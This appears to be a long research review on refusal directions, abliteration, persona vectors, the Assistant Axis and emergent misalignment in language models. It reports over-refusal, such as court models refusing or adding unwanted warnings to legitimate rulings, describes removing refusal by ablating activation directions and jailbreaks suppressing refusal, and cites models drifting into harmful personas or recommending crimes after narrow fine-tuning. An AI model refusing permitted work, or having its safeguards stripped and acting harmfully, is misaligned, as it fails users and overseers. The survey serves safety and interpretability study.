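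Over-refusal looks less like a single signal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The average direction for these mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, and it varied from task to task. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but reduced over-refusal less. A developer who used this ablation to correct over-refusal would therefore lose more of the correct refusals than of the mistaken ones.

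### When one dimension is enough

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Adding dimensions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. A response counts as a success only if it is coherent.

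The researchers tested subspaces with one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension was enough in both models. Several different directions worked, much as they did for Wollschläger and colleagues.

The researchers also told the models to refuse every request, even one to compare nuclear fission with fusion. Five dimensions, however, were not enough to control these refusals, which the paper calls refusal in general contexts. Ablation did little in Llama, while in Qwen it changed some refusals but also made many responses incoherent. The subspaces for safety refusals also had little effect on these instructed refusals.

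This failure is weaker evidence than the success with one dimension, since another method might find a better subspace. The researchers built the general subspaces from the text of finished refusals and acceptances, which may capture the wording of a refusal better than the model's decision to refuse. There is also reason to expect a difference, since a model that refuses because it was told to is following instructions. That is a general capability, so suppressing it may well do wider damage.

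### The same direction in other languages

The refusal direction found with English prompts also works in other languages, which suggests that it isn't tied to particular English words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Ablating the English direction greatly increased harmful answers in all of them. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts also worked across languages, usually bringing the share of harmful requests answered to about 90% or more. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

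Yoruba was the main exception. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1 8B answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 2% in English. A shared refusal direction can't help much if a harmful request doesn't activate it, and even in languages where the models usually refused, their activations separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly than in English.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested Qwen2.5 14B. Refusal directions transferred broadly if they came from languages in which the model had at least partial safety behavior, but those from languages with very weak safety behavior didn't reliably control refusal in any language. The similarity between two directions did not fully predict how well one would work in place of the other.

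### Representing refusal and controlling it

A network can use more dimensions to represent refusal, including the reason for it and the style of the reply, than someone has to change to control it. This explains why most of these results are compatible. In the example with two signals, two dimensions represent the case for refusing, but changing one is enough to reverse the decision.

The cones, the 11 directions and the long tail of features suggest that several dimensions represent refusals that come from safety training. But one dimension is usually enough to control these refusals, as the mixed direction and the transfer between languages suggest. Nobody has yet shown how many dimensions are needed to control refusals that follow from an instruction.

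Whether refusal is separable from general capability depends mainly on what controls it. If changing one dimension stops refusal with little loss of general capability, refusal is separable, however many other dimensions represent it. The extra dimensions don't necessarily make refusal harder to remove, and they could make it harder to defend, because protecting one direction would leave others that can also be used to stop refusal.

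Refusal could occupy more dimensions without being entangled with capability. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. Between a random direction and a random five-dimensional subspace, it is still only about √(5/4,096), or 0.035. The incoherence in Qwen therefore probably has more to do with which directions the researchers removed than with how many.

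Even when only one direction is ablated, the choice of direction affects how much performance drops on other tasks. Across seven models, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, while ablating the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues optimized lowered them by 3.1. So some of the apparent overlap between refusal and truthfulness came from an imprecise direction. The rest may be real, or a better direction might reduce it further.

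### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model has to recognize that a request is harmful before it can refuse for that reason. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for these two steps at different points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer had activations like those of other harmful requests. At the last formatting token after the request, their activations were more like those of harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

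A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

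The harmfulness direction gives the more informative result, because a direction that merely produced refusals should not produce "Certainly". The "No" under refusal steering could mean that the model still judged the request harmless, or only that the direction favors negative words. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may simply make the model produce words of refusal, without a deeper decision to decline.

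Later work suggests that the separation between harmfulness and refusal varies across models and layers. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's judgments. An apparent effect in Llama-3.1 8B disappeared in a test that matched steering strength and compared the harm direction with random ones. *HARC* (2026) reports that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes with depth, and that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

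Models can also still represent harmfulness after refusal is removed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found little change in how the models represented harm. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated OLMo-3's refusal direction, its accuracy on moral judgments barely changed, from 75% to 73%. Accuracy changed more in Llama-3.1 8B.

On its own, the model's surviving knowledge that something is harmful counts as preserved capability, not as evidence that its good values survived. A model needs this knowledge to warn someone about a poison, but could also use it to choose the more dangerous of two poisons. To show that a disposition to avoid harm also survived, researchers would have to find that the knowledge still affected what the model did, for instance by making it give safer answers or add warnings even though it no longer refused. This is Soares's distinction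 between knowing what people want and caring about it.

Developers can still use this knowledge to detect harmful prompts. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past refusal, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. But a detector prevents harm only if something acts on its output, such as a rule that blocks the reply, and anyone running their own copy of the model can leave that rule out.

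## What a model loses when refusal is removed

Removing a refusal direction, an edit known as abliteration, can leave much of a model's knowledge of harm in place. People who publish abliterated models often advertise that the edit changes nothing except refusal. Most of the evidence for this comes from short tests with harmless questions, on which Arditi and colleagues found little change except on TruthfulQA. Later studies have found larger losses on harder tasks, as well as changes that a standard benchmark wouldn't detect.

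### One model before and after

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violent and sexual offenses in detail, so models sometimes refuse to process them or add unwanted warnings. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing refusal from Llama 3.3 70B would solve this. On 5,200 prompts built from 100 passages in public rulings, refusals fell from 6.8% to zero and warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%.

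They also ran standard benchmarks on both versions of the model.

| Test | What the score measures | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating popular misconceptions | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| XSTest | Harmless requests refused | 3.6% | 0% |
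| HarmBench | Harmful requests answered | 14.5% | 55.5% |

Three of the four capability scores moved by less than one point, but the TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points. If we ignore changes smaller than one point, refusal in this model looks separable from academic knowledge, common sense and instruction following, but not from whatever TruthfulQA measures.

The edited model was worse at rejecting misconceptions, but its summaries were probably more faithful to the source documents. A judge model flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries for leaving out or softening explicit details, compared with 3.7% of the edited model's. This measure is shaky, but when the researchers read some of the outputs themselves, they also found that the original sometimes omitted crucial details of an offense.

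### Results from other models

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested 42 models edited to remove refusal on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. The average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, and Young considers differences of 1 or 2 points to be within the noise. Young also compared how much refusal remained in newer releases and their predecessors after direction-based removal. The difference ranged from 1 percentage point less in the newer release to 37 points more.

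Losses on some individual tests were larger than these averages. One edited OLMo 2 model lost 13.2 points on a test of writing short programs. In a separate experiment, a more thorough edit lowered Gemma 4 31B's score by 53 points on another coding test but by only 9.7 on MMLU-Pro, so testing only academic knowledge would have badly underestimated the damage.

Losses were more consistent on difficult reasoning tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compared four models before and after removal on competition math, graduate-level science and a set of hard reasoning problems. The edited models did worse in all but two of the comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score, so a score of 60% would fall to between 57% and 42%. The math test, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions, so a single result on it is weak evidence, but noise alone would rarely lower so many scores at once.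 The paper suggests that refusal and general capability are partly entangled.

Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, found that the raw refusal direction in one small model had a cosine similarity of about −0.22 with a direction for logic and +0.18 with one for coding, and attributed capability damage to imprecise removal. If that's right, the damage reflects the editing method more than how the model is organized. However, Cristofano measured how well edited models predicted the text of math and coding problems, not whether they could solve them. The method clearly matters a lot. In an earlier comparison cited by Young, changes in GSM8K scores ranged from +1.5 to −18.8 points.

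### How far a score can move by chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Suppose that a model answers a share p of n questions correctly. If two independent runs use separate samples, 95% of the differences between their scores will be smaller than about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

GSM8K has 1,319 questions. At 91% accuracy, two runs can differ by about 2.2 points through sampling alone. On MMLU, with 14,042 questions and 80% accuracy, they can differ by about 0.9 points.

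By this standard, Llama 3.3's drop of 0.7 points on MMLU could easily be noise. But it is also compatible with a true loss of 1.6 points, so it doesn't show that the model lost nothing. The drop on TruthfulQA is much too large to dismiss as noise, since the limit for that test's 817 questions is about 4.4 points.

Researchers can do better with a paired comparison, in which both versions of a model answer the same questions. Only the questions on which the two versions differ then affect the result. If b answers change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right, then

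change in score = (c − b)/n

standard error ≈ √(b + c)/n

If an edit spoils 25 correct answers on GSM8K and fixes 15 wrong ones, the score falls by 10 questions, or 0.8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points. The margin is this small because the original and edited models are either both right or both wrong on the other 1,279 questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 216 questions, and the margin would be 2.2 points. Young used McNemar's test, which applies the same idea by checking whether the numbers of spoiled and fixed answers differ by more than chance would explain.

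Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the editing process. Young repeated ten edits with a different random seed, and the share of harmful requests the edited model refused changed by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. Results from one edited model may therefore not hold for another made the same way.

### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Most MMLU questions have nothing to do with harm, and the multiple-choice format may also prevent refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with open-ended versions. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused some of the open-ended questions but almost never refused when they had to choose a letter. They chose the right letter about as often on questions they had refused in open-ended form as on questions they had never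 refused.

This may be because Llama's activations align less with the refusal direction on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. The cosine between the two was 0.11 to 0.12 on open-ended questions that Llama usually refused, but below 0.04 on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Ablation therefore has little to remove in the multiple-choice format, and when the researchers tried it, the models' choice of letter barely changed. The difference in activations was much weaker in Qwen.

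Harmless requests that look harmful are a better test, because they are more likely to activate refusal. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used such requests to compare the helpfulness of original models and versions with refusal removed. Their aim was to measure how much safety training reduces helpfulness in different languages, but their results also bear on what models lose when refusal is removed. In English, an automatic judge favored the originals by about 0.68 to 0.32 across three models. In a fourth, Qwen3 32B, it favored the edited version by 0.57 to 0.43. Needless refusals should have lowered mainly the originals' scores, yet three of the four originals were favored, so removing refusal may have made some models' answers worse. The judge may also simply have favored the originals' more cautious style.

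### Changes in judgment

Removing refusal can change a model's decisions without changing its skill. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared how original and edited versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model predicted whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in the coming week. Each version made 5,400 predictions over 18 weeks of data, using the same briefing material. The originals never refused, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of the edit.

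Both edited models predicted a rise more often than the originals did, Gemma by 12.2 percentage points and Qwen by 7.4. They also used fewer words such as "risk" and "doubt" when they had to argue against their own predictions. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen.

The edited models would have given users noticeably more optimistic investment advice, but a test of accuracy would not have shown the change because no version predicted the market well. Tests of instruction following would not have shown most of it either, since Qwen's results were identical before and after the edit and Gemma's were only slightly worse. Fafuła didn't try random edits of a similar size, so the optimism may not come from removing the refusal direction in particular.

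### Why automatic judges disagree

Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a reply is a refusal or is harmful. Agreement between these judges depends on the behavior they are checking for. Wuhrmann and colleagues used three judges and measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.98 for outright refusals and 0.75 to 0.80 for added warnings. For softened content, it was only 0.40 on summaries and 0.05 on translations. Every summary leaves something out, which makes deliberate omissions hard to identify.

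Editing a model can make refusal harder to recognize. Young compared a judge model with a search for stock refusal phrases. The two methods disagreed on 8% of the original models' replies to harmful requests and on 28% of the edited models' replies. One reason is that edited models often comply at length and then add a warning that contains one of the stock phrases.

Automatic judges of harmfulness can be badly wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 replies that one such judge had classed as harmful, most of them from attacks on models' safeguards. Human labelers considered only 1,437 of them harmful. The accuracy of four other judges on these replies often fell close to chance when the type of attack, the model or the topic changed. The replies came from unedited models, so the error rates may not carry over to edited ones. Still, the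 exact rate at which an edited model answers harmful requests is less trustworthy than a GSM8K score, because a program can check GSM8K answers.

### Complying and succeeding

A model that agrees to do something may still do it badly. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) nearly eliminated refusals in three coding models, but the smallest succeeded at the harmful task only 25% to 48% of the time, compared with 88% to 97% for the largest. Many safety evaluations don't distinguish between willingness and ability. For example, the people who labeled replies for Schwinn and colleagues judged whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

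It is hard to tell whether removing refusal leaves a model's skill at harmful tasks intact, because the original model refused those tasks and there is usually no earlier score for comparison. Researchers can instead train a model to refuse a harmless subject, such as mathematics, then bypass the refusal and compare its answers with those it gave before the training. Young cites a study by Nikolić and colleagues that did this with jailbreaks, some of which reduced accuracy by as much as 92%. Jailbreaks work through the prompt and may do more damage than editing the weights, but the same method would work for ablation.

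### A fair test of intact capability

A fair test would cover a wide range of tasks, especially those that refusal might affect. Besides mathematics and recall, it should include coding, open-ended writing, harmless requests with alarming content, popular misconceptions and decisions under uncertainty. The original and edited models should also differ only in their weights. Fafuła had to discard one set of results because the edited model came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions.

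Researchers should choose the acceptable loss before they see any scores, then compare it with the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, as Raj did for steering. In the GSM8K example, where the edit spoiled 25 answers and fixed 15, the interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.2. The edit passes if the acceptable loss is two points but fails if it is one. Reporting only that the drop was "not statistically significant" isn't enough, because almost any loss can be statistically insignificant on a small enough test.

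As a control, researchers can remove several random directions, scaled to change the activations about as much as removing the refusal direction does, and repeat every test. If the random edits do as much damage, researchers can learn little about refusal from the loss. Reblitz-Richardson's finding that Llama-3.1 8B got worse at moral questions is more convincing because the experiment included this kind of control.

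Because edits vary, Young recommends using at least two kinds of removal method and two random seeds, and having people check a sample of the judges' decisions. For each pair of models, checking 100 replies on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree would be enough to roughly estimate the judges' errors.

The test should also include long tasks, because small losses accumulate. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) explains that GSM8K is especially sensitive to damage because an early disturbance can carry through the later steps to a wrong answer. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98.5%, and one mistake ruins the result, success falls from 90% to 86% on a 10-step problem and from 37% to 22% on a 100-step problem. On a one-step question, the loss is half a percentage point, which is too small for two independent runs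 of MMLU to detect reliably. None of these studies tested edited models on jobs that take hours, such as building a complete piece of software.

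## Directions that set a model's character

Researchers have found that single directions can shift value dispositions, such as honesty or malice, as well as refusal. These dispositions affect behavior on many unrelated tasks, and those who argue that safety and capability are coupled expect them to be much harder to separate from skill than refusal is.

### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in activation space that represent character traits, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The method also takes a difference in means, but it compares two sets of the model's own replies instead of two sets of requests.

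*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to find a vector for each of ten personality traits. Given a description of a trait, a language model writes 40 questions, a scoring guide and five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. The vector, v, is the model's average activations on replies that show the trait minus its average activations on replies that don't.

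*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) includes an example question about what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. The malicious answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

To test the vector, researchers use it to steer the model while the model answers the remaining questions. A judge model then scores the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they show the trait. The table shows some of Feng and colleagues' results.

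| Trait | Subtracting v | No steering | Adding v | Adding 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23 | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Nervous | 7 | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Compassionate | 72 | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| Dependable | 69 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

Self-interest hardly rose, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. The results most relevant to separability come from subtracting good traits. Subtracting compassion or dependability lowered that trait's score by only about a fifth to a quarter, whereas ablating one direction nearly eliminates refusal in many models. Stronger subtraction might have lowered the scores further.

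*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two models. Steering amplified 16 of 19 general personality traits in Qwen3 8B, but only seven in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The researchers couldn't extract a vector for malice from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the malicious replies. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked in the original, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that the direction is missing.

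Nine traits concerned how a model carries out tasks, including whether it behaves ethically. Both models already showed all nine strongly, and steering barely strengthened them. But Zeng and colleagues only added vectors in these tests, so we can't infer from the result how hard such traits are to remove.

### The cost during use and during training

Developers can subtract the vector for a bad trait while the model is in use. In a second method, called preventative steering, they add the vector while fine-tuning the model on data that would teach the trait, then remove it afterward. If the added vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward it.

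According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues tested the method at many strengths on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For any one model and trait, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points.

Steering a model during use can affect its MMLU score just as little. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered two of the same models along six trait directions. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. However, they stayed this steady even when the steering was strong enough to make the models' writing incoherent. A stable MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that steering has left a model's abilities intact.

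How much capability a model loses also depends on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, across three methods tested in Llama 3.3 70B, steering toward honesty lowered MMLU scores by about 3, 13 and 16 points, and steering toward compassion lowered them by about 3, 7 and 4, respectively. The 16-point loss came from a method that steered harmless inputs too strongly. If one method can increase honesty with a 3-point loss, the larger losses don't show that honesty and knowledge are inseparable. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* likewise reports that steering along directions for moral concepts largely preserved MMLU scores.

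Trait directions seem to overlap more with refusal. When Tang and colleagues used preventative steering against hallucination in Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score stayed above 75%. The fine-tuning data had probably eroded refusal, and steering may have counteracted that damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and different safety benchmarks moved in opposite directions. (Each result comes from a single training run.)

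### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps whole characters rather than single traits. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with 1,200 responses per role from each model. They kept the responses that were sufficiently in character and averaged their activations to get a vector for each role.

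They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the role vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Four components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Character therefore takes up more dimensions than refusal, which a single direction usually controls, but very few of the thousands available. A different list of roles might have needed more.

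The first component measured how much a role resembled the default assistant. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as

a = (average for the default assistant) − (average for all roles)

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Steering toward the assistant end made the models give fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that cast them as a villain. They usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so the axis affects more than refusal.

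A role's distance from the assistant doesn't measure how good the role is. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles, distance had only a moderate correlation with harmful answers, between 0.39 and 0.52.

Part of the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. When completing "My job is to", the steered base models described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious callings less often. Post-training seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the models had already learned.

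### Drift and activation capping

Models can move along the axis without anyone steering them. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a user who was hinting at suicide.

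To prevent this, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for the component along the axis. With a scaled to length 1,

h' = h + max(τ − a·h, 0)a

If the minimum is 5 and the component is 3, capping adds 2a. If the component is 7, capping changes nothing.

In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Anthropic, which helped run the research, put the figure at roughly 50% in its own summary. Without capping, those jailbreaks worked at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter would still have succeeded with it. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly.

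The minimum was close to the assistant's own average, so capping must have adjusted many ordinary replies as well. The steady scores are therefore more informative than if capping had affected only villains. But Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same four tests, and Raj's steering experiments showed that such results can carry over poorly to a new test.

Capping also strengthens the assistant character, whereas the question of separability is about removing it. Lu and colleagues report that steering models far enough away from that character degraded their output, but they didn't run the four capability tests on models steered this way.

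### A control and what it selects

A small change inside a model could switch its character even if that character depends on much of what the model knows. Suppose a model can play both a doctor who warns against a dangerous dose and a poisoner who recommends it. Both characters need the same knowledge of pharmacology and the same understanding of what the patient wants, but a single number inside the model could determine which one answers. Changing that number would eliminate the doctor's good conduct without changing any pharmacology score, even though the doctor's judgment depends on knowledge that the model uses for everything else.

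In this example, safety behavior is separable in the sense that someone can remove it without reducing the model's capability. But the mechanisms that produce it are still entangled with capability. Being able to separate the control that selects a behavior is therefore only weak evidence that the mechanisms producing that behavior can be separated.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) similarly describes persona vectors as "gateway features", directions that give access to large repertoires of behavior already present in the weights. It argues this partly from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data makes it behave badly in general. The paper reasons that the narrow data couldn't have taught the model all of that behavior, so it must have been available already. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likewise compares a language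 model to an author who learns many characters in pretraining, with post-training selecting and refining one of them.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this account. They extracted working persona vectors from OLMo-3 7B after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. Refusal developed differently in OLMo-3, where the base model's refusal direction barely resembled the final one. The persona vectors also complicate the view that separability depends on when a model learns a behavior, since a single direction could still control a trait learned very early.

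Other evidence suggests that a model's different characters use the same system to represent different preferences. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks how much a model favors a task. In the default assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model took on a malicious persona, the same direction became strongly active for phishing.

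In each of two small models, Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in one layer that strongly influenced all six traits. When they disabled the most influential heads in Qwen2.5 7B, instructions to adopt a trait lost much of their effect, while MMLU scores and the coherence of the writing held steady. But amplifying harmful traits through these heads sometimes reduced knowledge and instruction following more than steering the whole residual stream did. The researchers conclude that harmful replies depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for reasoning. In two larger models, such heads appeared in several layers, so control of the traits may be less concentrated there.

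### What would count against this reading

If a trait direction selects a whole character, it should work in situations very different from those used to find it. Steering vectors often fail this test. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that rewording a prompt can weaken their effects, and that on some prompts they have the opposite effect. This could mean that the researchers extracted a poor vector. If better vectors also failed, the trait would look more like a collection of separate habits, each with its own trigger, which is closer to Pope's picture of values.

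Researchers would also have evidence against this view if they could destroy the components behind an assistant's moral judgment and leave every other character's knowledge of people intact. The values themselves would then be separable, as well as the control.

Most tests of persona vectors also score what a model says, which may not match what it does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering could affect a model's trait ratings and its strategic choices differently, particularly in forgiveness experiments. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, points out that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single chat exchanges, although models increasingly work as agents that use tools. If a vector made a model sound malicious in conversation but didn't change its actions as an agent, it would control little more than the model's tone.

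## Emergent misalignment and attempts to cut it out

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks paired with insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The key control experiment used nearly the same code but presented it in the training examples as material for a security course, and the broad misbehavior largely disappeared. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't be the whole cause. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the control changed the intent the code implied.

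Most later studies measure the effect the way Betley and colleagues did. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but about 50 or higher for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

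Emergent misalignment matters for separability because training on a narrow coding task changed how the model responded to questions about law, power and human life. If these behaviors were all controlled separately, most of them should have stayed the same. A shared control would explain the result, much as a persona vector can select a whole character.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of emergent misalignment. In the first, the model infers from bad training data what kind of author it is imitating, and uses the same representation of that author for every subject. In the second, training changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect other behavior too. Only the first implies that a mechanism controlling broad values existed before the bad training began.

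### A toxic persona and a shared direction

Emergent misalignment can also arise from training on data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on incorrect advice in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

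Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so emergent misalignment isn't simply a loss of refusal.

To find the cause of emergent misalignment, researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the fine-tuning that made the models misaligned, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

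One explanation is that some of the characters a model learned in pretraining would give bad advice. Training on bad advice makes such a character more active because this lowers the loss, but it also brings out the character's other behavior.

Wang and colleagues also describe two related studies from 2025. Anna Soligo and colleagues took the difference in means between a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding that direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it reduced misalignment in many different misaligned models. Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would induce misalignment, and managed it with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. An adapter that small could hardly contain a new set of values, which supports Beckmann and Butlin's view that the bad behavior was already available.

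In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with one feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning on bad data never pushed any of the four models above 35%. In the best cases, steering cut the rate in misaligned models to about 1%. Steering with randomly chosen features almost never produced coherent misalignment.

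However, only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected as promising could induce misalignment, and those that induced it best often failed to suppress it. If a single feature controlled the whole effect, that feature should be able to both induce and suppress misalignment.

### A subspace found before any bad training

These studies mostly looked for the control in models that were already misaligned, so the bad training could have created what they found. Nadaf looked for it before any such training, in the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-14B.

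The model first wrote a reply under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran the same reply through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, any difference in activations had to come from how the speaker was described. Nadaf repeated this for many replies in medicine, finance, sports and coding, and kept the four directions that best captured the differences in each field.

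The four fields gave similar persona subspaces. Their average overlap was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random four-dimensional subspaces of the model's 5,120 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.0008. That comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because subspaces for writing style overlapped across fields even more, at 0.80. A more informative result is that about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

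Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting the persona subspace out of its activations, which amounts to directional ablation of several directions at once. The model gave no misaligned answers to any of 83 groups of questions, compared with a misalignment rate of 27.7% when it was trained without the projection. Projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%.

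The rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf repeated the experiment after removing the subspace's partial overlap with a direction for the assistant character, similar to the Assistant Axis. This is evidence against the objection that the projection simply damaged that character. The random control is a bigger weakness, because it matched the persona subspace in dimensions and layers but not in how much of the model's activity it removed. A random projection that removed more might also have interfered with the bad training.

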